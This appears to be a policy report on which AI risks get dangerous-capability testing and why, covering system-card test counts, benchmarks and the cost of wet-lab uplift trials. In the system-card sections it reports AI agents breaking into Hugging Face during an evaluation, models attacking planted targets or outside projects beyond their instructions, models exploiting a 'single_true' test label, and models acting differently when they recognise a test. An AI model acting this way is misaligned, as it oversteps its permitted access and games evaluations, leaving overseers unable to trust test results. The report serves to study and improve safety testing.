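# How cost, security clearance and scarce expertise shape which AI risks get tested

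## What has to be in place before an AI risk can be tested?

Dangerous-capability testing checks whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help someone cause serious harm, or could cause it without anyone directing it to. The models tested are large general-purpose systems, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, that answer questions, write software and operate computers. Companies and governments rely partly on the results when they decide whether and how to release a model.

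Testers divide their work into risk domains, each a kind of harm that AI might enable or cause. The European Union's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that AI developers can sign, singles out four, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means an AI system acting in ways that the people responsible for it can no longer correct or stop. In practice, testers split the CBRN group further, because a virologist cannot judge an answer about warhead design.

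Coverage is how much testing a domain gets, taking into account the number of tests, their rigour, who runs them and how often. It does not by itself measure how large the risk is. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers and found that most of the policies that describe CBRN attackers concentrated on chemical and biological ones, with much less on nuclear and radiological.

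A domain is also too broad to test directly, so someone first has to define a threat model, which specifies who the imagined attacker is and what that person is trying to do. Zhang's survey shows how loosely developers do this. Magic, a small AI company, described a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million of computing on breaking critical infrastructure, but other policies mention only a "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actor. Two tests meant to measure cyber risk may therefore be based on quite different attackers.

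### Four kinds of test

The tests fall into four kinds, listed here roughly in order of increasing cost and realism, though a long automated cyber test can cost more than a small study with volunteers.

The cheapest kind of test is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with scored answers that testers can run again on each new model. LAB-Bench, for biology research, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions. Another set, from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions by PhD-level virologists on laboratory troubleshooting. The British government's AI Safety Institute (2024), renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, found that accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% for models from 2021 to 60% for models from 2023. The institute describes such question sets as potentially broad but shallow, and useful mainly for showing where to investigate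 further.

Interpreting a benchmark score requires a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also describes saturation, the point at which many models score near the top and the benchmark no longer separates them. Saturation is a problem for tests of dangerous capabilities because a low score gives some reassurance, but a high score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show whether the model could help with the dangerous task itself. Zhang recounts that by August 2025 the best models were within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance on a test of hands-on biological knowledge.

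In red-teaming, skilled people try to get a model to give dangerous help or behave dangerously. They can follow up a half-useful answer, rephrase a refused request, and notice errors that an answer key doesn't cover. When the AI Safety Institute worked with the company Faculty on red-teaming, basic prompting got past models' safeguards immediately, and more elaborate methods took a couple of hours. Bengio and colleagues report that the team's composition, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the outcome, and they warn that finding no risk does not mean the risk is low. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-teamers usually stop once harmful content appears, and rarely check what the same person could have found with a web search.

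Other tests have the model carry out a task itself, as an agent with tools such as a browser or a command line. In an early case from 2023, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do unaided, told an agent to steal a volunteer student's login details. The agent made a plan, researched the student accurately and drafted a convincing email, but failed to finish setting up an account to send it from. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but the set-up is still typical. Such tests need no human participants, so testers can repeat them many times, but somebody has to build a realistic environment for them. It is also increasingly unclear what the scores mean because, as Bengio and colleagues note, models have become more likely to recognise a test and behave differently in it.

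An uplift trial needs human participants. Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with ordinary tools such as web search. The trial measures it by giving a random subset of participants access to the AI and comparing their results with everyone else's. The word is also used in other ways, which causes confusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, while OpenAI has used it for the difference between one model version and the next.

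Many uplift trials take place on a screen. Zhang describes one from March 2026 in which novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with internet search alone. Only a wet lab, where people handle real biological or chemical materials, can test whether those novices could then do anything at a laboratory bench. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran a wet-lab trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They asked ten employees with no wet-lab experience to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous product. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

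On the first attempt, three of the five participants with AI finished all three days of work, compared with one of the five without it. That is an uplift of 40 percentage points, but with ten people it is close to uninformative. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that wide in its favour would still appear about one time in four. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the study was too small for statistically significant results. They also gave expert help to participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison even less clear.

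### What a test needs

The Los Alamos pilot had only ten participants, but it needed a staffed laboratory, a technician to check beforehand that the procedure worked, safety observers, an on-call expert, a mass spectrometer to confirm the product, approval from a human-subjects review board and safety training for every volunteer. Romero-Severson and colleagues say such studies can take months to plan and run. Few tests need all of that, but every test needs some mix of model access, money, facilities, qualified people, legal permission and time.

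Testers need more than the public version of a model. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, so a tester who has only that version learns about the refusals and little about the underlying ability. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the EU Code calls for developers to give outside evaluators access that includes the versions with the fewest safety measures, the model's written-out reasoning and its internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). The Code also excuses developers from outside testing if they cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts, so a shortage of evaluators can lawfully leave a model without an outside test.

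Testing an AI risk tends to require money, facilities and people together. Laboratory trials require heavy spending on staff and equipment, and agent tests require it for computing and for engineers to build the tasks. METR (2025) lists qualified evaluation teams and adequate resources among the standards in its template for company safety policies.

Lack of permission can rule out a test. Measuring some abilities directly would mean prompting a model to do part of the work of making a weapon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, accepts that ethics or cost may prevent a test that runs from start to finish. Evaluators then use proxy tasks like the proinsulin one and have to infer the danger from the results.

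Testers face a deadline before a model's release, and their results go out of date afterwards. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published at the model's launch in February 2026, has a section headed "evaluation integrity under time pressure". By the time the Los Alamos paper appeared in December 2025, OpenAI was selling newer models than o1. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* advises testing again when a model passes the previous best on general benchmarks, when it gets a significant update such as new tools, or when outside advances let users get more from an existing model. The Google DeepMind paper describes developers building in a buffer because nobody can test constantly, so that a model triggers concern some months, or some amount of computing, before it reaches the dangerous level.

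Developers do much of the testing themselves, on models nobody else can yet use. Government institutes test some of the same models. The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) says it evaluated 16 in its first year, and the US Commerce Department has its own centre, CAISSI (CAISI until autumn 2026). Institutes also hire contractors and work with non-profits. AISI's early partners included the security firm Trail of Bits and the non-profits METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. For some subjects the tester also needs a security clearance, which is a government's permission to see classified information. A well-qualified physicist may not have one, because clearance is a judgement about trustworthiness, and a person who does have one cannot freely publish what the test involved. Classification also affects developers who cooperate with the government. When the National Nuclear Security Administration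 (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, helped Anthropic build a filter for nuclear-weapons conversations, it had to keep some information classified, and the two sides checked the filter on hundreds of artificial test cases generated from NNSA's example prompts.

The needs differ by domain. The entries below are a rough guide to the more realistic tests in each one.

| Risk domain | Model access | Main expense | Facilities | People | Permission | Slowest step |
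|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Safeguards off | Lab staff | Wet lab | Biologists | Ethics, biosafety | Lab work |
| Chemistry | Safeguards off | Lab staff | Wet lab | Chemists | Ethics, safety | Lab work |
| Nuclear and radiological | Safeguards off | Expert time | Secure site | Weapons specialists | Clearance | Vetting |
| Cyber | Safeguards off | Computing | Simulated networks | Security engineers | Sometimes clearance | Building tasks |
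| Manipulation | Standard version | Participants | Online platform | Behavioural scientists | Ethics review | Recruitment |
| Loss of control | Internal reasoning | Computing | Sealed software | AI researchers | Seldom any | Building tasks |

In most domains, a question benchmark needs far less than this, only a few experts to write it and a small computing bill. Nuclear weapons are the exception because the correct answers may be classified.

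### Untested, weakly tested and unpublished

When a developer's public documents contain almost nothing about a risk, a reader cannot tell why from the documents alone. The risk may be untested, the test may have been too weak to report with confidence, or the test may have been thorough but its results kept secret.

Organisations are fairly open about which risks they leave out, but another organisation may test for those risks. The AI Safety Institute wrote in 2024 that it had chosen areas where the risks were significant and plausible and where it or a partner had the skill. Its work on misuse covered chemical and biological weapons and cyber attack, but not nuclear weapons. Another government tests for those, as the US Department of Energy's *AI* web page states that the department, through NNSA, leads nuclear and radiological testing of advanced models for the United States.

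Weak testing is easier to miss, because readers see that the domain was tested. In the institute's early cyber study with Trail of Bits, experts scored models on the separate steps of an attack. The institute pointed out that the study had no baseline of people working without AI, so it could suggest which steps a model might help with but could not measure uplift. Even serious testing can lead to an uncertain conclusion. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5 model did not cross the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

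Testers have defensible reasons for not publishing all their work. The AI Safety Institute keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can game them, and publishes only some of its results. Developers also withhold material. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 system card links to a redacted version of the company's August risk report. Zhang accepts that secrecy may keep dangerous information from spreading, but objects that it makes the quality of the work hard for others to verify.

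A public statement that a named body tests for a risk, like the Department of Energy's, is enough to show that the risk is being tested. Judging whether a test is strong or weak requires the sample size, comparison group and method, which secrecy hides. For nuclear risk, an outsider can know that tests happen but have very little idea how good they are.

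## Which risks are tested most, and which least?

Biology, cyber attack and loss of control get most of the testing that developers publish. Chemistry and manipulation get little, and nuclear and radiological weapons almost none. The pattern is clearest in system cards, which developers publish with new models to describe their safety testing. One long example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, came out on 3 September 2026 with the first model that OpenAI has placed at Critical, the top level of its scale for cyber capability.

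### Counting the tests of one model

The table below counts the tests in that card. A test counts once if OpenAI gives a separate result for it in the parts on dangerous capabilities, the model's behaviour, or how well people can monitor the model. A suite of 226 hacking challenges therefore counts the same as a single task. The count leaves out tests of refusals and other safeguards, because they measure the protection around a model, not what the model can do. Tests of AI research ability go under loss of control, as in OpenAI's policy. The last column shows whether the domain was among the four risks that Anthropic put first in a February 2026 report.

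| Risk domain | OpenAI's own tests | What they consist of | Part played by people | Outside tests | Anthropic priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 10 | 4 question sets, 6 prediction or design tasks | Experts helped set the pass marks | SecureBio, 7 | Yes |
| Chemistry | 0 | None | None | 0 | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological | 0 | None | None | 0 | No |
| Cyber | 8 | 6 automated suites, 2 attacks on real software | Experts supervised 2 tests | Irregular, 3 | No |
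| Manipulation | 0 | None | None | 0 | No |
| Loss of control | At least 19 | 5 on AI research, 8 on behaviour, at least 6 on evading monitors | Human results for comparison in 2 | UK AISI, 6; Apollo Research, 1 | Yes |

These numbers come from one company's account of one model, and another company's card would give different ones.

Biology has the most carefully grounded tests. The four question sets test whether a model could help a novice with the bench work that OpenAI regards as a main obstacle to making a known biological weapon. The pass marks come from experts who answered the same questions. SecureBio recruited 36 virologists for its troubleshooting set, and OpenAI used 19 scientists with doctorates for another set and 12 for a third. Astra beat the pass mark on three of the four.

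One of those three results depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. On 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on knowledge, Astra scored 63% against a pass mark of 80%. It had refused many of them, and OpenAI counts refusals as correct so as not to underestimate the model. Counting them this way raised the score to 90%.

The six harder tasks test whether a model could help an expert design something new, and most involve predicting laboratory measurements. For one of them, the company Velocity Bio supplied unpublished data on 411 mutations of a human protein, and OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts to help set the score that would cause concern. Astra scored below the level of concern on all six. None of the ten tasks is an uplift trial, and the card's capability section includes no trial in which people worked with Astra. OpenAI refers to earlier wet-lab uplift studies and accepts that more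 of them could change its conclusion.

Chemistry has no test of its own. OpenAI rates Astra High, one level below Critical, for biological and chemical weapons together, and uses the biology results for both. It says it puts biology first because biological threats are potentially more severe. This is cautious as long as models are at least as good at biology as at chemistry, but the chemical risk of a model that is better at chemistry could be missed.

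In cyber, OpenAI mostly tests attacks on software. Besides running the six automated suites, it had Astra try to break into a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. OpenAI's experts supervised both attempts for safety but were told not to suggest ideas. Astra broke into the browser in 29 hours, then needed another 12 after the experts found that the first version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. It broke into the kernel in less than 12 hours.

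Irregular, an AI security company, ran three more test suites. In the largest, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's own findings, perhaps because the two companies define "hardened" differently. Readers who had only OpenAI's results would have had no reason to ask how it defined the term.

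Loss of control is the risk tested most, and its methods are the least settled. Many of the tests put a model in a simulated workplace and record whether it oversteps its instructions. In one test, OpenAI planted a second target beside extremely hard hacking problems to see whether a model would attack it to get the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a serious attack in 55% of attempts and Astra in none. OpenAI built this test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July 2026.

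UK AISI ran a related test with more worrying results. It put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where an internet connection seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside software projects in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. UK AISI isn't sure how much of this was because Astra suspected it was in a simulation.

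Apollo Research had only three days to test Astra, which voiced awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way. OpenAI ran all five tests of AI research ability itself.

Anthropic's selection overlaps with OpenAI's. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, the evaluations under the company's main safety policy cover chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment. Anthropic also put extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity in Claude Fable 5.1, its September release. Both companies use SecureBio's virology questions, which Anthropic used in its June card with a contribution from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. After someone has written a good question set and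 paid for the expert baseline, other developers can run it cheaply, which adds to biology's existing lead.

### Counting questions instead of tests

A study from a year earlier seems to show almost the reverse. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured how well six popular benchmarks, with 194,955 questions in total, match the EU Code of Practice. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash label each question with the abilities and tendencies from the Code's list that the question tests. To check the labels, researchers marked up 597 of the questions by hand. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.75 for abilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

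The Code does not specify which abilities and tendencies belong to which of its four main risks, so the researchers mapped them themselves. By their figures, harmful manipulation gets 88.2% coverage, CBRN 1.7%, cyber offence 0.8% and loss of control 0.4%. In the Astra table, by contrast, manipulation has no tests.

Most of this comes from how questions were mapped to risks. Of the 171,846 labels counted under manipulation, 104,640 are for a tendency to make things up, 56,249 are for discriminatory bias, and only 642 are for manipulating, persuading or deceiving people. Most of the labels for making things up come from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions on 57 subjects, because a wrong answer to a factual question counted as a hallucination. The percentages are also based on labels, so a question with two labels can count twice.

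Most of the questions counted under the other risks are also only loosely related to them, so the six benchmarks barely test any of the four risks. Only 17 of the 3,396 questions counted under CBRN are about CBRN capabilities, and only 31 of the 1,595 counted under cyber are about offensive cyber skills. Loss of control has 844 questions, but 813 of them are about misalignment with human values, and Prandi and colleagues found that these mostly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. No question tests whether a model can evade oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research.

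That result is fair for general benchmarks, and it is a good reason for developers not to offer them as evidence of safety. But it is a weak measure of testing overall, because the six benchmarks leave out an important one. Prandi and colleagues reviewed the public documents of five developers before choosing the six, and their list shows OpenAI and Anthropic using SecureBio's benchmark, which they did not include. That benchmark alone has 322 questions, compared with the 17 they found for all of CBRN.

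They acknowledge that companies also commission specialised and often confidential tests from groups such as METR and Apollo, but argue that these tests fall outside any standard system of public accountability. The Astra card, for example, includes findings from Apollo, UK AISI, SecureBio and Irregular, but each group used its own methods, and nobody could compare the results with another company's.

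Zhang's survey of company policies, with its tilt towards chemical and biological attackers, fits the Astra card better than *Bench-2-CoP* does.

### The reasons developers give

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four risks: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones of both kinds, sabotage by an AI system inside an organisation that relies on it, and automated research that speeds up technical progress to a dangerous pace. Anthropic does not regard these as the only risks that matter, and leaves any further legal requirements to separate documents.

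Anthropic argues for including sabotage because the possible harm could be large. It supposes that a sabotaging model raises the probability of a global catastrophe by 50%. The extra expected harm would then be half the original expected harm of the catastrophe, which would put sabotage nearly level with the worst risks on the list. Anthropic thinks an increase of that size is at least plausible once models are about as capable as its own research scientists. It also says that working on sabotage gives the company early experience with problems it expects to face later.

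The ranking does not depend on how dangerous current models are. Anthropic rated the current risk as very low for automated research, very low but not negligible for sabotage and for known weapons, and low but with substantial uncertainty for novel weapons. A company can also give some attention to domains that are not on its list of top risks. The same report has no separate section for cyber attacks or nuclear weapons, but Anthropic restricts cyber help in its models and worked with NNSA on a filter for nuclear weapons.

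OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is broader because OpenAI wrote it partly to satisfy the EU Code and a Californian law on frontier AI. It covers risks of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, and has a section on each of the Code's four main risks. Its reasons for testing some of these four less than others are of quite different kinds.

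Biological risks are tested more than chemical ones because they are judged more severe, as in the Astra card. Nuclear and radiological risks are tested less, mainly because of limited access. OpenAI argues that building a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. The difficulty of getting fissile material partly suggests that the risk is smaller, but classification only explains why OpenAI can't measure it. OpenAI plans further research on nuclear threats with national security bodies. For now, its CBRN capability levels name biological and chemical threats but no nuclear ones, so even a worrying nuclear result would not trigger a level.

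OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory. It estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks but is still working out how to assess this one. It also maintains that monitoring after release deals with many of the dangers better than testing beforehand, and gives influence operations as an example. This argument has some merit, because a covert campaign depends on accounts, audiences and scale that would be hard to reproduce in a test before release. But monitoring finds a campaign only after it has started, and only if it runs on a service the company can watch. A developer could also recruit people online before release and measure whether a new model changes their minds more than the previous one did. This would give some warning, though it would not predict an election campaign.

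Loss of control has tests but few agreed thresholds. OpenAI has three capability levels for it, which it calls exploratory except where they concern AI systems improving themselves. Most of the tests counted in the table's last row therefore have no settled score at which OpenAI would have to act. Some parts of the risk are newer and have fewer tests. Prandi and colleagues found no benchmark questions on collusion between AI systems, though collusion is on the Code's list. The Astra card has one test of whether the model follows improper instructions left for it on a message board, and OpenAI says it is still developing others.

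### What a count of tests misses

A count of the tests in the Astra card gives the weakest as much weight as the strongest. One of the ten biology tests asked models to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI did not tell them that only one would, but some versions of the model worked it out from a label in the test software containing "single_true". Astra still scored zero, and OpenAI is retiring the test. In the public cyber suite ExploitBench, Astra got full marks even at its lowest reasoning effort. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

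Of the 18 biology and cyber tests OpenAI ran, it is retiring two and considers two others possibly saturated. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 99% on another cyber suite when allowed four attempts. About a third of the 18 therefore have little left to measure, although the high cyber scores helped OpenAI conclude that the model was dangerous. A large wet-lab trial and a ten-person pilot like the one at Los Alamos would each add one to the biology row, the same as any of these tests.

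Comparing system cards can mislead, because some rely on tests done for another model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, bases part of its safety case on the model being no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. Anthropic reasoned similarly about Opus 4.8. A short list of new tests may be reasonable for such a model, but it would look like neglect in a table comparing cards.

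Unpublished work doesn't appear in the table either. OpenAI shares the details of its biological attack scenarios only with selected outsiders, and its internal safeguards report is fuller than the public version. The zero for nuclear and radiological risk is the hardest to interpret, because NNSA may or may not have tested the model.

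## Why are laboratory trials expensive, and is money what limits them?

Biology gets more testing than most domains, but nearly all of it is done on computers. Only a handful of uplift trials have been run in wet labs. The largest took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Its organisers have published detailed results and one of them has published the cost, so it is the best trial to study to learn what stops people from running more.

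### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial run by Active Site, a research non-profit formerly known as Panoplia Laboratories. Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the laboratory techniques involved. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups came to a laboratory five days a week for eight weeks, for a total of 39 four-hour sessions.

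The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. The internet group had search engines, YouTube, databases and forums, and software on their laptops and the network blocked AI tools. Nobody could message an outsider for help, and staff taught only safety. Participants had to work out for themselves which methods, equipment and materials to use.

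Five tasks together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid and an exercise in measuring genetic material. The organisers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody practised the whole process from start to finish.

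Active Site ran the study more like a drug trial than a typical AI test. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups at random, and the team registered its main measure in advance. Two couriers with no part in the analysis collected the samples, and the two groups' work arrived mixed together, so the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Participants did know which group they were in, which is unavoidable in this kind of study.

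The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain that difference. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%.

On individual tasks, however, the AI group did better in four of the five, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group. It did slightly worse at assembling DNA (16% against 18%). Because so few people completed the core, Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that people with AI succeeded at a typical task 1.42 times as often as people without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both a moderate handicap and a large benefit, though the model gives about an 86% probability that AI helps.

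People with AI also got further before they failed. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people must pass the earlier steps of a task to reach the later ones, so an early lead shows up again at later steps.

The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than its organisers had expected. For example, they expected 58.5% of the internet group to assemble the DNA, but only 18% did. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core. If so, about 75 people per group would give 90% power, which means a 90% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Only 6.6% of the internet group completed the core. At that rate, Hong and colleagues put the power at 36% for a doubling of the odds of success (a rise to about 12%)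 and 73% for a tripling (a rise to about 17%). The trial would therefore probably have missed a doubling, which would have been worth knowing about.

### What $1.9 million bought

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to a February 2026 METR post by Luca Righetti, a senior author who works at METR. That is about $12,400 per participant, or $80 for each hour a participant was due to spend in the laboratory.

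Righetti gives only the total, but the design of the trial suggests where much of the money went. Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing. At an assumed $20 an hour, their pay would come to about $480,000, a quarter of the total. The trial also needed a fully equipped laboratory for two shifts a day, safety officers to watch participants who had never worked in a laboratory, commercial DNA sequencing to check their work, and software to record what everyone looked up. An ethics board and a biosafety committee had to approve the plan. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, mostly before or after the eight weeks in the laboratory.

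He compares this with two widely used biology benchmarks. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), SecureBio's set of 322 troubleshooting questions, cost an estimated $0.4 million, and LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million, which is roughly $1,200 a question for each. The largest published wet-lab trial therefore cost less than LAB-Bench but nearly five times as much as VCT.

Righetti argues that cost is less of a barrier than people assume, because AI companies could share it or government institutes could run the trials. He says most of the costs are fixed, and once participants are in place it is easy to give them another AI model to use. He thinks the scarce resource is talent, above all people who are excellent at running operations. Someone has to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval, recruit 153 people who are free for eight weeks, and search hundreds of pages of conversations for places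 where a model gave bad advice.

He has a stake in this, because he helped run the trial and his post advertises jobs at Active Site. He also separates money from talent too sharply, since salaries are part of a trial's cost and an organisation with more money can usually hire better people. For his claim to hold, good staff for this work must be hard to find at any reasonable salary, or a new team must need a year to become competent whatever it is paid. That is plausible for a kind of study that hardly anyone has run before, but his evidence is one team's experience.

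The pilot at Los Alamos offers some support. Los Alamos is a national laboratory, so it already had the lab space, biologists, safety procedures and a pool of employees to recruit from. Even so, the pilot had only ten participants, and Romero-Severson and colleagues name the choice of task as the main technical barrier. A good task has to be safe, resemble something a real attacker would do, and be hard enough that people without AI mostly fail. The researchers suspect that finding one would take "an immense investment in running volunteers" through candidate tasks.

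Active Site had the same difficulty. Its organisers consulted experts and ran pilots but still misjudged how hard the tasks were. They now suggest larger pilot studies or longer trials. Either would take more staff time and money.

Money couldn't have bought everything the trial needed, either. Active Site used the models with their classifiers turned off, and Hong and colleagues thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with design and operations. A richer group that the developers did not trust might have had to run a trial in which participants spent part of their time trying to get past the models' refusals.

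### How the size of the effect changes the bill

Righetti's comparison of trials with benchmarks uses the price of a trial that was too small to reliably detect an effect of the size it found. A larger trial would cost more, and how much more depends on the size of the effect its organisers want to detect.

For a trial with two equal groups, a common approximation for the number of people needed in each is

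n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. The 7.85 comes from asking for 80% power and accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Suppose that 5% of people succeed without AI, close to what Active Site found. To detect a rise to 20%, the formula gives about 72 people per group, or 144 in all. At $12,400 each, that is about $1.8 million, almost exactly the trial that Active Site ran. Detecting a rise to 10%, an effect one-third the size (5 percentage points instead of 15), would take about 430 people per group, or 860 in all, which is six times as many. If cost rose in proportion, that trial would cost about $10.7 million.

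The $10.7 million is an upper bound, because it counts the full cost of the first trial more than five times, including design work that a larger trial would need to do only once. If 60% of the original $1.9 million was fixed, each extra participant would add about $5,000, and the trial of 860 would cost about $5.4 million. Nobody has published the real split between fixed and per-participant costs. Righetti's remark about fixed costs doesn't settle it, because he is talking about adding AI models. Giving the same people one more model to choose from is much cheaper than recruiting more people, but a separate result for the new model would require another group of the same size.

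Extra money can't easily shorten a large trial. If Active Site put 860 people through the same laboratory in groups of 153, it would need six rounds of eight weeks, which is most of a year. It could rent more laboratories and run the rounds at the same time, but it would then need more safety officers, coordinators and people who know how to run such a trial, and these are the people Righetti says are missing.

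Part of the solution is to choose a task that a fair number of beginners can manage, because the trial then needs fewer people and is much cheaper. Detecting a doubling of the success rate from 5% to 10% takes 430 people per group, but detecting one from 40% to 80% takes only 20. Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos instead wanted a task that almost nobody in the internet group could finish, because there can't be much uplift from AI to measure if everyone succeeds without it. That is true, but a task that almost everyone in both groups fails is no better unless the trial is very large. Active Site learned useful things from cell growing, where about half of the internet group succeeded, and very little from the core sequence.

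Whether money is the limit depends on how small an effect a trial must detect. For another trial of the same size, Righetti is probably right that finding the team is harder than finding the $1.9 million, which any large AI developer could afford. Money and time would both matter for a trial that could detect a rise from 5% to 10%. The real effect could be even smaller. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median forecast that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated with 2026 models. A trial would need about 2,200 people in each group to tell 7% from 5%.

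### What a benchmark costs per year

Righetti argues that the low cost of rerunning a benchmark on new models is a short-lived advantage. Biology benchmarks are useful largely because they can show that models still do worse than experts, and models now beat most benchmarks within months. Someone then has to pay for a harder one. The table shows what each test would cost per year if a new one were needed every year or every six months.

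| Test | Cost once | New one every year | New one every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | $0.4 million | $0.4 million | $0.8 million |
| LAB-Bench | $2.9 million | $2.9 million | $5.8 million |
| Active Site trial | $1.9 million | $1.9 million | $3.8 million |

On these figures, running a trial every six months costs less than replacing LAB-Bench that often, but nearly five times as much as replacing VCT. A repeat trial should also be cheaper than the first, because the tasks and procedures already exist. Replacing a benchmark should save less, because most of the cost is presumably in writing new questions.

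The calculation favours trials too much, though, because it counts the ageing of benchmarks but not of trials. Active Site's result describes models from mid-2025, and rerunning the trial on a newer model would take another eight weeks in the laboratory. VCT stopped being reassuring almost as soon as it appeared, because in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. By Righetti's accounting, VCT's useful life was close to zero. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic were both still using it in 2026, because it can rank models and show how fast they are improving.

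### Two smaller studies

The ten-person Los Alamos pilot is the published study most similar to the Active Site trial. It gave each participant two attempts at a three-day task. The gap between the groups was 40 percentage points after the first attempt but shrank after the second, by which point four of the five people with AI and three of the five without it had finished all three days. Laboratory analysis then confirmed the intended product for only three people with AI and two without. Romero-Severson and colleagues call such studies expensive and time-consuming but give no figure for theirs.

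They don't think such studies should aim for statistical significance. People vary too much in aptitude and motivation, they argue, so a study should record in detail how participants use the AI and where they go wrong. Their best finding is of this kind. An early version of ChatGPT with video and voice kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Small studies are worth running because they can show how AI misleads a beginner, but large ones are still needed because a company or government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release also needs to know how often the AI succeeds.

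A much cheaper design leaves out the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had little or no scientific background and answered questions from six sets, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and mostly did one long task each, with or without AI.

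Novices got about 17% of answers right with AI and about 5% without it. The headline improvement of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds. The ratio of success rates, which is the measure Active Site uses for its 1.42, is about 3.4. Novices with AI also scored higher than the experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert results.

| | Active Site | Los Alamos | On-screen study |
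|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 10 novices | 57 novices |
| Setting | Wet lab, eight weeks | Wet lab, three days per attempt | Computer, up to 13 hours per task |
| Comparison | Two random groups | Two random groups | Same people with and without AI (10); separate groups (47) |
| Models | Mid-2025, three companies | OpenAI's o1 | Mostly mid-2025, three companies |
| With AI, then without | 5.2% and 6.6% finished the core tasks | 4 of 5 and 3 of 5 finished | About 17% and 5% of answers correct |
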